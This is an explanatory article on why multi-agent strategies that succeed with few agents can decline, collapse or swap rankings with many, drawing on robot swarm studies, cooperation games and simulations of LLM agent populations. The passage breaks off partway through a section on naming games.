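# Why strategies that work with few agents can fail with many, and how to test for it

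## What changes when the number of agents grows

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers that act in the same surroundings and affect one another's results. Examples include robots in a warehouse, drivers on a road network, and AI assistants that use the same online service. Designers usually compare behaviours with a handful of agents, then use the best one with many. This often works, but sometimes the chosen behaviour gets worse as the number of agents grows, stops working, or does worse than an alternative the designers had already rejected.

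*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "an entity that selects actions according to a strategy". This is how the word is used in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. It is broader than the current usage, in which an agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with tools. For example, it includes a robot that runs ten lines of steering code.

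A strategy, or policy, is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. A learned strategy comes from training, evolutionary search or a language model rather than being written by hand. Willis and colleagues asked language models to describe a strategy in plain words, then had the same model turn the description into a program. Such a program stays the same once play begins, but it can still respond to events. For example, "Contribute if at least half the group contributed last time" produces different actions in different groups. Willis and colleagues note that such a program fails to adapt only when play reaches situations that its conditions do not cover. A much larger number of agents can create such situations.

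Population size, written N, is the number of agents in the whole system. Group size, n, is the number that take part in one game or task. A chess club with 500 members has N = 500 and n = 2. A strategy has a small-scale win if it scores better than the alternatives in a test with few agents. Whether that win lasts depends a good deal on what grows.

### What "more agents" can mean

In an invented example, four robots carry parcels between two rooms through a doorway that lets one robot pass at a time. Each delivery takes a robot 100 seconds, including 5 in the doorway. Under the "direct" rule, a robot drives up to the doorway and goes through as soon as it is free. Under the "stop-line" rule, a robot waits several metres back until the way is clear, which reserves the doorway for 5 extra seconds per delivery. With four robots, the doorway is mostly empty, and the direct rule does better.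 It yields nearly 4 deliveries every 100 seconds, compared with at most 3.8 under the stop-line rule.

With 40 robots in the same building, the direct rule would require 200 seconds of doorway time in every 100 seconds. At best, the robots make 20 deliveries per 100 seconds, five times the output from ten times as many robots. At worst, the robots waiting at the doorway block the ones trying to come out, and deliveries stop. The stop-line rule keeps the doorway clear, and deliveries continue at about 10 per 100 seconds.

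Adding agents to a fixed space raises density, the number of agents per unit of space or resource. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) recommend testing robot swarms this way rather than enlarging the space to keep density constant, because they consider coping with density part of coping with size.

If the building grows tenfold too, with ten doorways and four robots at each, the direct rule works as well as it did before, even though the number of robots has risen just as much. Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles*, enlarged the arena along with the swarm in their simulations. The floor grew ninefold, from 32 by 16 metres to 96 by 48, while the largest swarm grew sixteenfold, from 1,024 robots to 16,384. Density therefore still rose, though far less than it would have on a fixed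 floor. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes an experiment that kept the number of simulated agents at 100 and varied the size of the grid. Crowded grids led mostly to grouping and sparse ones mostly to dispersion, so density can change behaviour even when the number of agents stays the same.

The population can also grow while each encounter stays the same size. If 40 robots share the work in shifts, with never more than two near the doorway, no crowd forms, but each robot meets any particular colleague in only one encounter out of 39, compared with one in three in a population of four. Robots following a rule such as "give way to whoever gave way last time" then have far fewer past encounters with each colleague to go on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) study this kind of growth in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent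 systems*. At each step of their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word and gain points if the words match. Only the population size, N, varies.

Willis and colleagues do nearly the reverse. In their simulations of how strategies spread by imitation, they keep the population at 512 but have agents play each game in groups of either 4 or 64. Each agent's reward depends on what everyone else in its group does, just as a robot's wait depends on everyone who arrives at the doorway in the same minute. A report that a strategy "works with 512 agents" is therefore of little use without the group size, n.

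A strategy can fail even when the total number of agents stays the same, if more of them adopt it. Suppose 4 out of 40 robots follow a new rule, "use the side door when the main one is busy". The side door is quick for those 4, but it can get crowded if all 40 adopt the rule. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, model this for drivers, some of whom follow a navigation app while the rest keep to fixed preferences. In their model, whether part of the traffic fails to get through the network depends on the share of drivers who follow the app.

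Lastly, the number of agents can grow while the task stays the same size. For a pile of exactly 100 parcels, four robots need 2,500 seconds, and 40 robots under the direct rule need at least 500, because each parcel still takes up 5 seconds of doorway time. Most tests that put teams of language-model agents on a shared problem are of this kind.

The conditions an experimenter holds fixed matter as much as those that grow. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, point out that an added unit may bring more capacity for work, as a robot does, or more work to be done, as a new database user does. They also give an example that depends on a constant workload. Three robots that link up can cross a gap too wide for one, but no team would ever cross if the experimenter widened the gap in step with the team. *A Scalable and Adaptable Multiple-Place Foraging Algorithm for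 Ant-Inspired Robot Swarms* (2016) instead holds total robot time constant. In the same arena, 4 robots search for 120 minutes and 64 robots for 7.5, so every swarm gets 480 robot-minutes. This comparison shows how much each size of swarm collects per robot-minute, but not how much 64 robots would collect in two hours.

### Why most tests are small

One reason is that the joint action space, the set of all combinations of actions the agents can take at one moment, grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of N agents has m possible actions, there are m^N combinations. With 5 actions each, 4 agents have 5^4 = 625 combinations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through the example of 10 agents, which have 9,765,625, and the 40 robots at the doorway would have about 9 × 10^27. A learning method that keeps a separate value estimate for each combination becomes useless well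 before 40 agents.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents by trial and reward), lists three other difficulties that come with adding agents. Each agent sees a smaller part of what is going on. Its surroundings keep shifting because the other agents are learning too. It also becomes harder to work out whose action earned a shared reward.

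A common compromise is to train the agents together, using a shared component that takes in every agent's observations and actions, and then let each agent act on its own. According to *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), this usually limits training to a few dozen agents, and changing their number requires retraining because the shared component takes input of a fixed length. The paper's method avoids this by training one strategy per type of agent. Two strategies, trained in under 27 minutes in total, were used in systems of 7 to 1,000 agents.

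So the size of the joint action space is a much stronger reason to train with few agents than to test with few. Once each agent has its own copy of a strategy, running 1,000 copies takes roughly 100 times as much computation as running 10, which is often feasible for a short program.

It is less affordable when each agent is a language model that someone has to pay for at every step. In a simulated fire with one to five such agents, described in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026), the amount of text processed rose steeply with each agent added. Researchers economise where they can:

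- *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports conversations of 200 rounds for groups of one, three and five agents, but only 30 rounds, with two runs per model, for groups of ten.
- *Silo-Bench* (2026) goes up to 100 agents and pays for it with a single run of each configuration.
- *Emergence World* (2026) covers five simulated societies over 15 days, all with the same ten starting agents and all on cheaper models. Varying the population is left for later.
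- *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) has scaling in its title and reaches nine agents.

Two methods reduce the expense of running many agents. Willis and colleagues query a model only when it writes its strategy, not during play, which lets them simulate hundreds of agents. Flint and colleagues record how likely a model is to choose each word in every possible state of an agent's memory, then simulate agents from those probabilities. Both methods suit simple games with few actions, but it is hard to see how either would work for agents that write software or browse the web.

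Then there is habit, which the standard benchmarks (shared test problems on which researchers compare methods) reinforce. Many come with set team sizes: a scenario may have three soldiers or eight, and whoever wants a score on it uses that number. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review several dozen benchmarks and list the number of agents in each. Some typical entries:

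| Benchmark | What the agents do | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Prepare meals in a shared kitchen | 2–4 |
| RWARE | Fetch goods in a warehouse | 2–4 |
| Hanabi | Play a cooperative card game | 2–5 |
| MPE | Move and signal in simple two-dimensional games | 2–6 |
| SMAC | Fight battles in the video game StarCraft II | up to 27 |
| Neural MMO | Survive in a large game world | 16–128 |
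| Language-model benchmarks | Negotiate, divide up tasks, play team games | typically 2–8 |

A few others, including simulators of city traffic and trains, also support more than 100 agents, so large tests are possible, but most methods become known for their results on smaller ones. Tests in robotics are also usually small. Harwell and Gini found in 2019 that studies of both simple and complex swarm behaviour typically used 20 to 40 robots, though a few used hundreds.

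Flint and colleagues observe that even studies of collective behaviour have tended to compare one agent with one group of a fixed size. "Nobody thought to vary the number", Flint says of current practice in Quadir's August 2026 account of the work for City St George's, University of London. Such a comparison can show that a group differs from an individual, but not at what size the difference begins or whether it keeps growing. Finding that out requires a size sweep, an evaluation that runs the same strategies at several numbers of agents.

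### Four patterns

When researchers do vary the number, the results fall into four broad patterns, and a single system can show more than one of them.

**Gradual decline** is the mildest change. Each added agent contributes less than the one before, and eventually the total may fall as well. In Milner and colleagues' simulated warehouse, 5 robots delivered 9 items, 100 robots delivered 74 and 150 robots delivered 69. Output per robot fell long before total output did, so it matters which of these measures a study reports.

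A formula by the computer scientist Neil Gunther, which Hamann and Reina discuss, gives a feel for how this happens. It expresses the output of N units as a multiple of the output of one:

S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ stands for time lost in queues for shared resources, and κ for time lost keeping every unit coordinated with every other. If both are zero, output grows in proportion to N. If only κ is zero, output levels off near 1/σ. If both are above zero, output peaks at a critical size and then falls.

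With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001, values picked for illustration, four units do the work of 3.4. Output peaks at 31 units, at about 9 times that of a single unit, and falls to 6.3 times with 100. The coordination term lowers output by about 1 per cent with four units, which most experiments would not distinguish from noise, but with 100 it is the largest term in the denominator.

**Collapse** is a fall in performance to near the worst possible level, and it may happen in only some runs. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated warehouse traffic and found a range of loads at which some runs worked almost perfectly while others, under the same load, jammed completely. Averaging such runs gives a moderate performance that hardly any of them had.

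**Reversal of ranking** means that one strategy overtakes another as the number of agents grows. The number at which this happens is the crossover size. In Harwell and Gini's 2019 simulations, robots that kept track of the objects they had seen collected more in small swarms, while robots that wandered at random collected more in the largest. Reversal is the pattern to worry about when choosing between strategies, because it makes the choice wrong even if every candidate still performs tolerably. If all candidates decline equally, the forecast is too optimistic but the choice is still correct.

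Performance can also **improve with size**. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) warn that many mechanisms that work with few agents stop working well with many, but report that theirs did not. Their agents bargained in pairs over how to divide a sum of money, in populations of 10 to 10,000. When agents could drop partners who made poor offers, the share of successful bargains rose with population size. Small tests can therefore also lead people to reject a good strategy. Harwell and Gini (2020) illustrate this in *Improved Swarm Engineering* with a curve on which interacting robots outperform the same number of independent robots only from about 50 robots upwards, so a trial with 20 would have found no benefit.

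The causes differ between kinds of system. In cooperation games, each agent's contribution usually matters less as the group grows, and agents face mixtures of opponents that never occur in small groups. Chance can decide the outcome in a small group of language models, but slight shared tendencies decide it once the group is large. Robots and vehicles get in each other's way, and disturbances grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. Teams of AI agents spend more of their effort on coordination, and agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

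## Games of cooperation: weaker incentives and different opponents

In a social dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, but everyone ends up worse off if nobody cooperates. Overfishing is a common example. These games are good for studying the effect of the number of players because their payoffs are simple enough to work out by hand.

In the studies of such games below, larger groups mostly hurt cooperation, while larger populations often helped it.

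### What a contribution is worth in a larger group

In a public goods game, each player starts a round with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a number k and divided equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes therefore gives up 1 unit and gets k/n back from it, a net loss of 1 − k/n.

Suppose k = 2. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2, and if nobody does, everyone gets 1. This is true at any group size, but the cost to an individual contributor is not the same:

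| Group size n | Return to the contributor | Net loss | Others who must follow to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 127 |

The last column matters in repeated games, where contributing now may lead others to contribute next time. Each extra contribution from someone else is worth k/n to a contributor, who breaks even if n/k − 1 others follow. That is one other person in a group of four and 31 in a group of 64.

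Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, write the gain from defecting (not contributing) in a group of n players as C − B/n, where C is the cost of contributing and B is the total benefit a contribution produces. This gain grows with n, which they call the group size paradox.

The loss grows only because k stays the same. If k rose in proportion to n, a contributor would get back the same amount in a group of any size. Some real goods work this way. A bug fix in shared software is worth the same to the programmer who made it whether the software has ten users or 1,000, but a donation to a pot that the members split is worth less to the donor the more members there are. Whether size weakens incentives therefore depends on which kind of good a system has.

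The effect of group size on cooperation also varies in experiments with people. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game but less in a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

### Rewarding and punishing in a crowd

When two people play repeatedly, a player who gets cheated can stop cooperating, and the loss falls on the cheat. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing takes the same amount away from every other member, including those who did nothing wrong. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* that it is hard to know whom to reciprocate in a group.

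Stewart and Plotkin worked out how much this matters. They call a cooperative strategy robust if, once everyone uses it, no non-cooperative newcomer can earn enough to spread. Their condition for robustness multiplies the effect of punishment by

(N − n) / (N − 1).

This factor is the share of the other players who are outside a defector's group at any one time. Those outsiders go on cooperating and earning well, so the defector falls behind them, even though the punishment also hurts the rest of its own group. In a population of 100, the factor is 0.97 for groups of 4 and 0.36 for groups of 64. If all 100 play in one game, the factor is zero. Punishment then lowers everyone's earnings together, so the defector does not fall behind.

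Generosity, here meaning sharing the gains from cooperation rather than trying to come out ahead, also protects cooperation less in larger groups. When the whole population plays one game, the only robust cooperative strategies resemble tit-for-tat (copying what the others did last time), and these break down when players make mistakes.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of ten in which both strategies and memory could evolve. When players met in pairs, they evolved longer memories, cooperators replaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory hardly lengthened and defection stayed more common.

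Mistakes are a problem for group strategies in general. Under the all-or-none rule that Pinheiro and colleagues studied, a player contributes if everyone did the same thing in the last round, and otherwise keeps its unit. If one member mistakenly keeps its unit while the others contribute, everyone keeps their unit in the next round. That round is unanimous, so everyone contributes in the one after. The group therefore loses about one round of cooperation per mistake, but larger groups make more mistakes.

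Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derived the resulting share of cooperative actions. If each player slips with probability ε, and players wait for K unanimous rounds before contributing, the share is

ε + (1 − 2ε) [(1 − ε)^n + ε^n]^K.

With K = 1 and slips in 1 per cent of actions, this gives 95 per cent cooperation for n = 4, 53 per cent for n = 64 and 8 per cent for n = 256, although only the number of players changes. Cooperation falls faster under a stricter rule. With K = 3, it drops from 88 per cent at n = 4 to 15 per cent at n = 64. Reducing slips to 0.1 per cent of actions would raise cooperation among 64 players using K = 1 from 53 to 94 per cent.

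Zhang and colleagues also propose a more forgiving rule, under which players overlook a single disrupted round if enough unanimous rounds came before it. By their formula, a version that requires two unanimous rounds in a row would raise cooperation among 64 players from 53 to 70 per cent, again with 1 per cent slips. So part of the decline comes from the harshness of the original rule, which a designer can change.

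The all-or-none rule can also carry over to larger groups. Pinheiro and colleagues let strategies compete in a population of 100, with groups of 2 to 10, and all-or-none behaviour did best at every group size. However, they raised the multiplier in proportion to group size, so a contributor always got back 85 per cent of its own contribution. Their result therefore shows that the rule can work in somewhat larger groups when incentives do not weaken, but does not cover cases where they do.

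Even players with a common goal can have trouble coordinating in large groups. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a guessing game in which players see only feedback on the group's combined result. Groups of people and language models both did worse as they grew, but the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, but no language models, kept the same guess for a whole game. More people did this in larger groups, which left fewer players to coordinate.

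### The same programs in groups of 4 to 256

Willis and colleagues tested language models' strategies in far larger groups. Their motivating example is many people's AI assistants sharing an online service with a usage limit. Each assistant can take as much as possible for its own user or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone.

Three small models wrote the strategies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one, for a total of 9,216. The wording of the prompts varied, with "altruistic" or "prosocial" for the collective attitude, for example, and "opportunistic" or "self-interested" for the selfish one. Each program receives the group size as an input, so it can run in a group of any size. It also receives the number of other players who cooperated in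 the last round, but not which ones. A game lasts 20 rounds.

- **Public goods.** This is the game described above, with k = 2.
- **Collective risk.** If at least half the group contributes, everyone gets 2. Players who keep their unit have 1 on top of that. A contribution makes a difference only if the group would otherwise be exactly one short. If all the others decided by tossing a coin, the chance of this would be 37.5 per cent in a group of 4 and about 10 per cent in a group of 64.
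- **Common pool.** Players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, and take either a modest share or twice as much. Whatever they leave grows back. From a full stock, one greedy player in a group of 4 lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent. One in a group of 64 lowers it by 0.8 per cent.

Willis and colleagues first had each model's strategies play one another in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested every possible mix of collective and selfish strategies, with 200 random draws for each mix. They scored the results by welfare efficiency, which runs from 0 for the lowest total reward the game allows to 1 for the highest.

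In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies were the most robust in groups of four and scored well in every mix, even when all of them were selfish. In groups of 64, however, they were only about 50 per cent efficient, even when all of them were collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well together at every group size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have had good reason to choose Gemini for this game, even though it would have been a poor choice for groups of 64.

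In the collective risk game, group size mattered most when most strategies were selfish. Welfare then fell faster in larger groups for all three models. In the public goods game, the mix of selfish and collective strategies made the clearest difference. Claude's and GPT's groups did badly once the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent, while Gemini's maintained good welfare even when every strategy was selfish. This made Gemini the most robust model in the public goods game, although it was the least suited to large groups in another game.

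Weaker incentives cannot directly explain these results, because the same finished programs ran at every group size and only the situations they encountered changed. Willis and colleagues do not identify the cause of Gemini's decline, though they found that its collective programs were less cooperative than Claude's or GPT's. In tests covering every possible history of a short four-player common pool game, Gemini's programs cooperated 33 per cent of the time, Claude's 51 per cent and GPT's 67 per cent.

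The published code does show one way in which size alone can alter a program's behaviour. A typical collective program by Claude, for the public goods game, uses these rules after the first round:

| Share of others who contributed last round | Chance of contributing now |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 100% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 70% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 40% |
| Under 10% | 25% |

In a group of four, a player has three opponents, so the share who contributed can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The rule in the third row therefore never applies, no matter how many four-player games a tester runs. In a group of 64, it applies whenever 7 to 15 of the other 63 players contributed.

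### What spreads when users copy success

Weaker incentives matter more when people choose between strategies. In Willis and colleagues' simulations of imitation, each of the 512 users has a model and an attitude. In every generation, users play at least four games in randomly formed groups, then compare their results with those of a random other user. The better that user did, the more likely they are to copy the user's model and attitude. Anyone who switches receives a new program of the chosen kind. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, with these results at the end:

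| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare efficiency, n = 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare efficiency, n = 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with a collective attitude, n = 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with a collective attitude, n = 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In the collective risk game, the larger groups had more or less stopped contributing. Efficiency at n = 64 was 23 per cent, and a group of that size gets 24 per cent if nobody contributes. The 23 per cent is higher than the other results for n = 64 but no better. The worst total in this game comes when the group misses its target by one contribution, because many players have then contributed for nothing.

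Which models won also depended on group size. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies made up 84 per cent of the population with groups of four and 19 per cent with groups of 64. In the public goods game, the share of selfish GPT strategies rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent.

Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains why small groups got better results in the public goods and common pool games. A small group can easily be made up entirely of collective members. If such groups do much better than the rest, the collective attitude can spread, even though collective users earn less than selfish ones within a mixed group. When half the population is collective, the chance that a random group is entirely collective is 1 in 16 for a group of four and about 1 in 18 billion billion for a group of 64.

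A simplified example shows how this can tip the balance. Suppose half the players in a public goods game never contribute. The other half contribute in the first round, and then for as long as everyone else did so in the previous round. With k = 2 and 20 rounds, the average earnings are:

| | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional contributors | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| Players who never contribute | 20.8 | 21.0 |

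In groups of four, a conditional contributor has three partners of its own kind one time in eight, and then earns 40, which is enough to put conditional contributors ahead on average. In groups of 64, conditional contributors practically never have only partners of their own kind, and contributing only brings them a loss in the first round.

The example depends on contributors being able to stop contributing. If they always contributed, they would earn less on average than the others at both group sizes, because random grouping gives both kinds of player roughly the same partners.

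When Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the results hardly changed, although they had expected more games to weaken group selection by evening out the luck of who gets good partners. For n = 4, efficiency was 63, 57 and 90 per cent. This suggests that cooperation in small groups did not depend on a few lucky users, and it fits better with an advantage in average earnings, as in the example above.

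They also tried making users four times more or four times less sensitive to payoff differences. Groups of 64 remained far less efficient than groups of four in all three games, so the main finding does not depend on the exact strength of imitation.

There are several reasons not to read it as a forecast. All three models are small, and Willis and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort to save money, so stronger models might write programs that handle large groups better. Players have only two actions and cannot communicate, build reputations or revise their programs during a game. Real users also stay with a product out of habit, or because switching is a nuisance. The simulation of imitation used only two group sizes, so it cannot show where between 4 and 64 cooperation breaks down, or whether it does so suddenly.

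### Whom a strategy meets

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player cooperates or defects. In the best-known version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to what happened earlier.

Population size matters here because a strategy's success depends partly on how it does against copies of itself. Researchers often study this with the Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of constant size:

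1. Every player plays a match against every other player and adds up its payoffs.
2. The model picks one player to copy, with odds in proportion to total payoff.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, with equal odds for all.
4. This repeats until everyone uses the same strategy.

Suppose i players use strategy A and the other N − i use strategy B. Let a be A's payoff against A, b its payoff against B, c the payoff of B against A, and d the payoff of B against B. The average payoffs per match are then

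A: f = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

B: g = [c·i + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

With one player of each kind, N = 2 and i = 1, so f = b and g = c. The payoffs a and d disappear because neither strategy plays against a copy of itself. The outcome depends only on which strategy scores higher in their one match.

Take two simple strategies over 200 rounds. Defector always defects. Grudger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. When they meet, Defector gains 5 in the first round and both get 1 in each later round, so Defector wins by 204 to 199. Two Grudgers, however, get 600 each. This is how a single Defector does among Grudgers:

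| Population size N | Defector's average | Grudgers' average | Chance that Defector takes over | Chance if payoffs were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 204 | 199 | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 204 | 399.5 | 20% | 33% |
| 14 | 204 | 569 | about 0.01% | 7% |

Adding one more Grudger turns Defector from the slight favourite into the clear underdog, even though every match between the two strategies has the same result as before.

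The formula also suggests that such effects should level off quickly as N grows. When one of the N players is a newcomer, each other player has (N − 2)/(N − 1) of its matches against its own kind. This share is 0 for N = 2, 50 per cent for N = 3, 67 per cent for N = 4, 83 per cent for N = 7 and 92 per cent for N = 14.

### A test with 164 strategies

In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) ran the Moran process for all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14. The strategies came from a public software library and ranged from classics such as tit-for-tat to neural networks. According to the journal version (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018), each match lasted 200 rounds, and they repeated the process 1,000 times for each pair and starting mix.

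They ranked each strategy as an invader, by how often a single copy took over a population, and as a resistor, by how often a population held out against a single newcomer. Some of the ranks as invaders were:

| Strategy | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 7 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 2 | 43 | 80 | 87 | 101 |
| ZD-Extort-4 | 16 | 81 | 107 | 136 | 145 |
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 23 |
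| Evolved FSM 16 | 31 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | 29 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Evolved FSM 16 is a set of rules with 16 internal states, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned to score well against many different opponents. Strategies tuned in this way usually don't defect first. At N = 2, Evolved FSM 16 ranked below 30 others, so keeping only the top 30 at that size would have eliminated the best invader for larger populations.

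ZD-Extort-4 failed for another reason. It is an extortion strategy, a kind that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) analyse in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. An extortioner adjusts its moves so that its gain above the payoff for mutual defection is χ times its opponent's gain, where χ is greater than 1. It therefore never does worse than its opponent. But when two extortioners meet, neither gains anything above that payoff, so extortion becomes less successful as it spreads.

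Hilbe and colleagues show that win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, always earns more than an extortioner in direct competition if the population is larger than 1 + χ. In their simulations with a much wider range of strategies, extortion no longer did well in populations above about 10. Larger populations also had higher average payoffs.

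Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a related family of generous strategies, which forgive defection, does well in all but the smallest populations. Knight and colleagues' results agree on the direction but are much less favourable. One generous strategy, ZD-GTFT-2, rose from rank 112 to rank 70 as an invader, still only about the middle of the field. Knight and colleagues attribute the difference partly to match length, since the earlier theory assumes indefinite play, and partly to the richer set of opponents.

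Some strategies were good resistors at every population size. Collective Strategy ranked first from N = 2 to N = 14. It opens with a "handshake", cooperating once and then defecting once, and afterwards cooperates only with opponents that opened the same way. When most of the population are its own copies, nearly every match is cooperative, and newcomers score poorly. Two strategies trained for this study, at N = 12 and N = 10, also evolved handshakes. Both were among the top five resistors at every size from 3 to 14, so their training at one size carried over well to others.

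Knight and colleagues conclude that performance in a small population says little about performance in a large one. Their data support something narrower. Here is how many of the 16 best strategies at each smaller size were also among the 16 best at N = 14:

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As invaders | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| As resistors | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

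The same six strategies were the best resistors in populations of N = 3 and N = 14, and the top two invaders were the same at N = 7 and N = 14. Knight and colleagues note that ranks are fairly stable above N = 2, and that only the results for N = 2 correlate poorly with the rest. A population of two is a bad guide to larger ones because strategies never meet their own copies there. The results for N = 7 predicted those for N = 14 quite well, although a few strategies kept falling in rank as the population grew, such as Collective Strategy as an invader.

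These results provide little evidence about populations of hundreds, since the largest had 14 players. Each population also contained only two strategies. With many strategies, a larger population could include opponents that a smaller one lacks, and the ranks might take longer to settle.

### When a larger population helps

Hilbe and colleagues found higher payoffs in larger populations. Stewart and Plotkin found a similar effect in public goods games, where a larger population made cooperation more robust as long as the group size stayed the same. For any group size, a large enough population allowed robust cooperative strategies to exist.

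Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a similar effect with language models that chose their moves during play. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of the 120-unit target, there is a set probability, which the researchers varied, that everyone loses their remaining units. Each player would contribute 20 units if they split the target equally.

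The researchers tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in groups with different mixtures of two models. They then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would come to dominate if users tended to copy whoever earned more.

With a population of six, all agents play in the same group and face the same outcome. Whoever contributes least therefore keeps the most, whether or not the group reaches its target. The model that contributed least did best, and groups then succeeded less often. With a population of 30 playing in random groups of six, an agent's average earnings also depend on how often its groups succeed. At moderate and high risk, this favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

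Willis and colleagues also had language models play a collective risk game, and in their version larger numbers did harm. They enlarged the group, whereas Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the group at six. But Willis and colleagues calculated their result for a group of 30 from six-player games, so it assumes that the models would behave the same way in the larger group.

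## Groups of language models: chance outcomes in small groups, fixed outcomes in large ones

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, heads comes up more often than tails in 65 per cent of series of 3 tosses, 75 per cent of series of 11, 98 per cent of series of 101 and practically every series of 1,001. The bias is the same in every case, but only a long series shows it reliably.

Similarly, when copies of a language model have to agree on a word, luck largely decides which word wins in a small group, but the same word wins every time in a large one. Unlike coin tosses, agents affect one another, and their interaction can make a preference too weak to notice in one agent decide the result in a large group every time. It can also lead the group to the opposite of what a single agent would choose.

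### The naming game

In a naming game, a population tries to settle on a common word with nobody in charge. Unlike in a social dilemma, the players' interests do not conflict. The version that Flint and colleagues used works like this:

1. The program picks two agents at random from a population of N.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice.
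3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers both words and the result, but forgets anything older than its last five encounters.
5. The program picks a new pair. N encounters make one round.

Agents start with empty memories, so an agent's first choice shows its individual preference. A run ends when at least 98 per cent of the last 3N encounters were matches, or after 1,000 rounds. The instructions give the player's goal as scoring as many points as possible, but do not mention a wider population. Any agreement across the whole group therefore comes from many separate attempts to match one partner at a time.

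Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Each population consisted of copies of a single model.

Each encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two players can choose either word. There are therefore 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of zero to five encounters. Flint and colleagues measured each model's word probabilities for all 1,365 and used those probabilities in the large simulations.

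They also checked this shortcut against live answers from Phi-4, using a memory of three encounters. The shortcut's probabilities differed significantly from the live ones in 4 of 64 cases, about as many as chance would produce. In three further comparisons, live populations settled on each word about as often as simulated ones.

### What changed with population size

For the pair "White" and "African", a GPT-4o agent with an empty memory has no preference. Populations of such agents nevertheless favoured "African":

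| Population size N | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Someone who ran 20 tests with three agents would typically see "African" win about 12 times. A fair coin flipped 20 times would land heads at least 12 times about a quarter of the time, so the tester would have little reason to suspect a bias.

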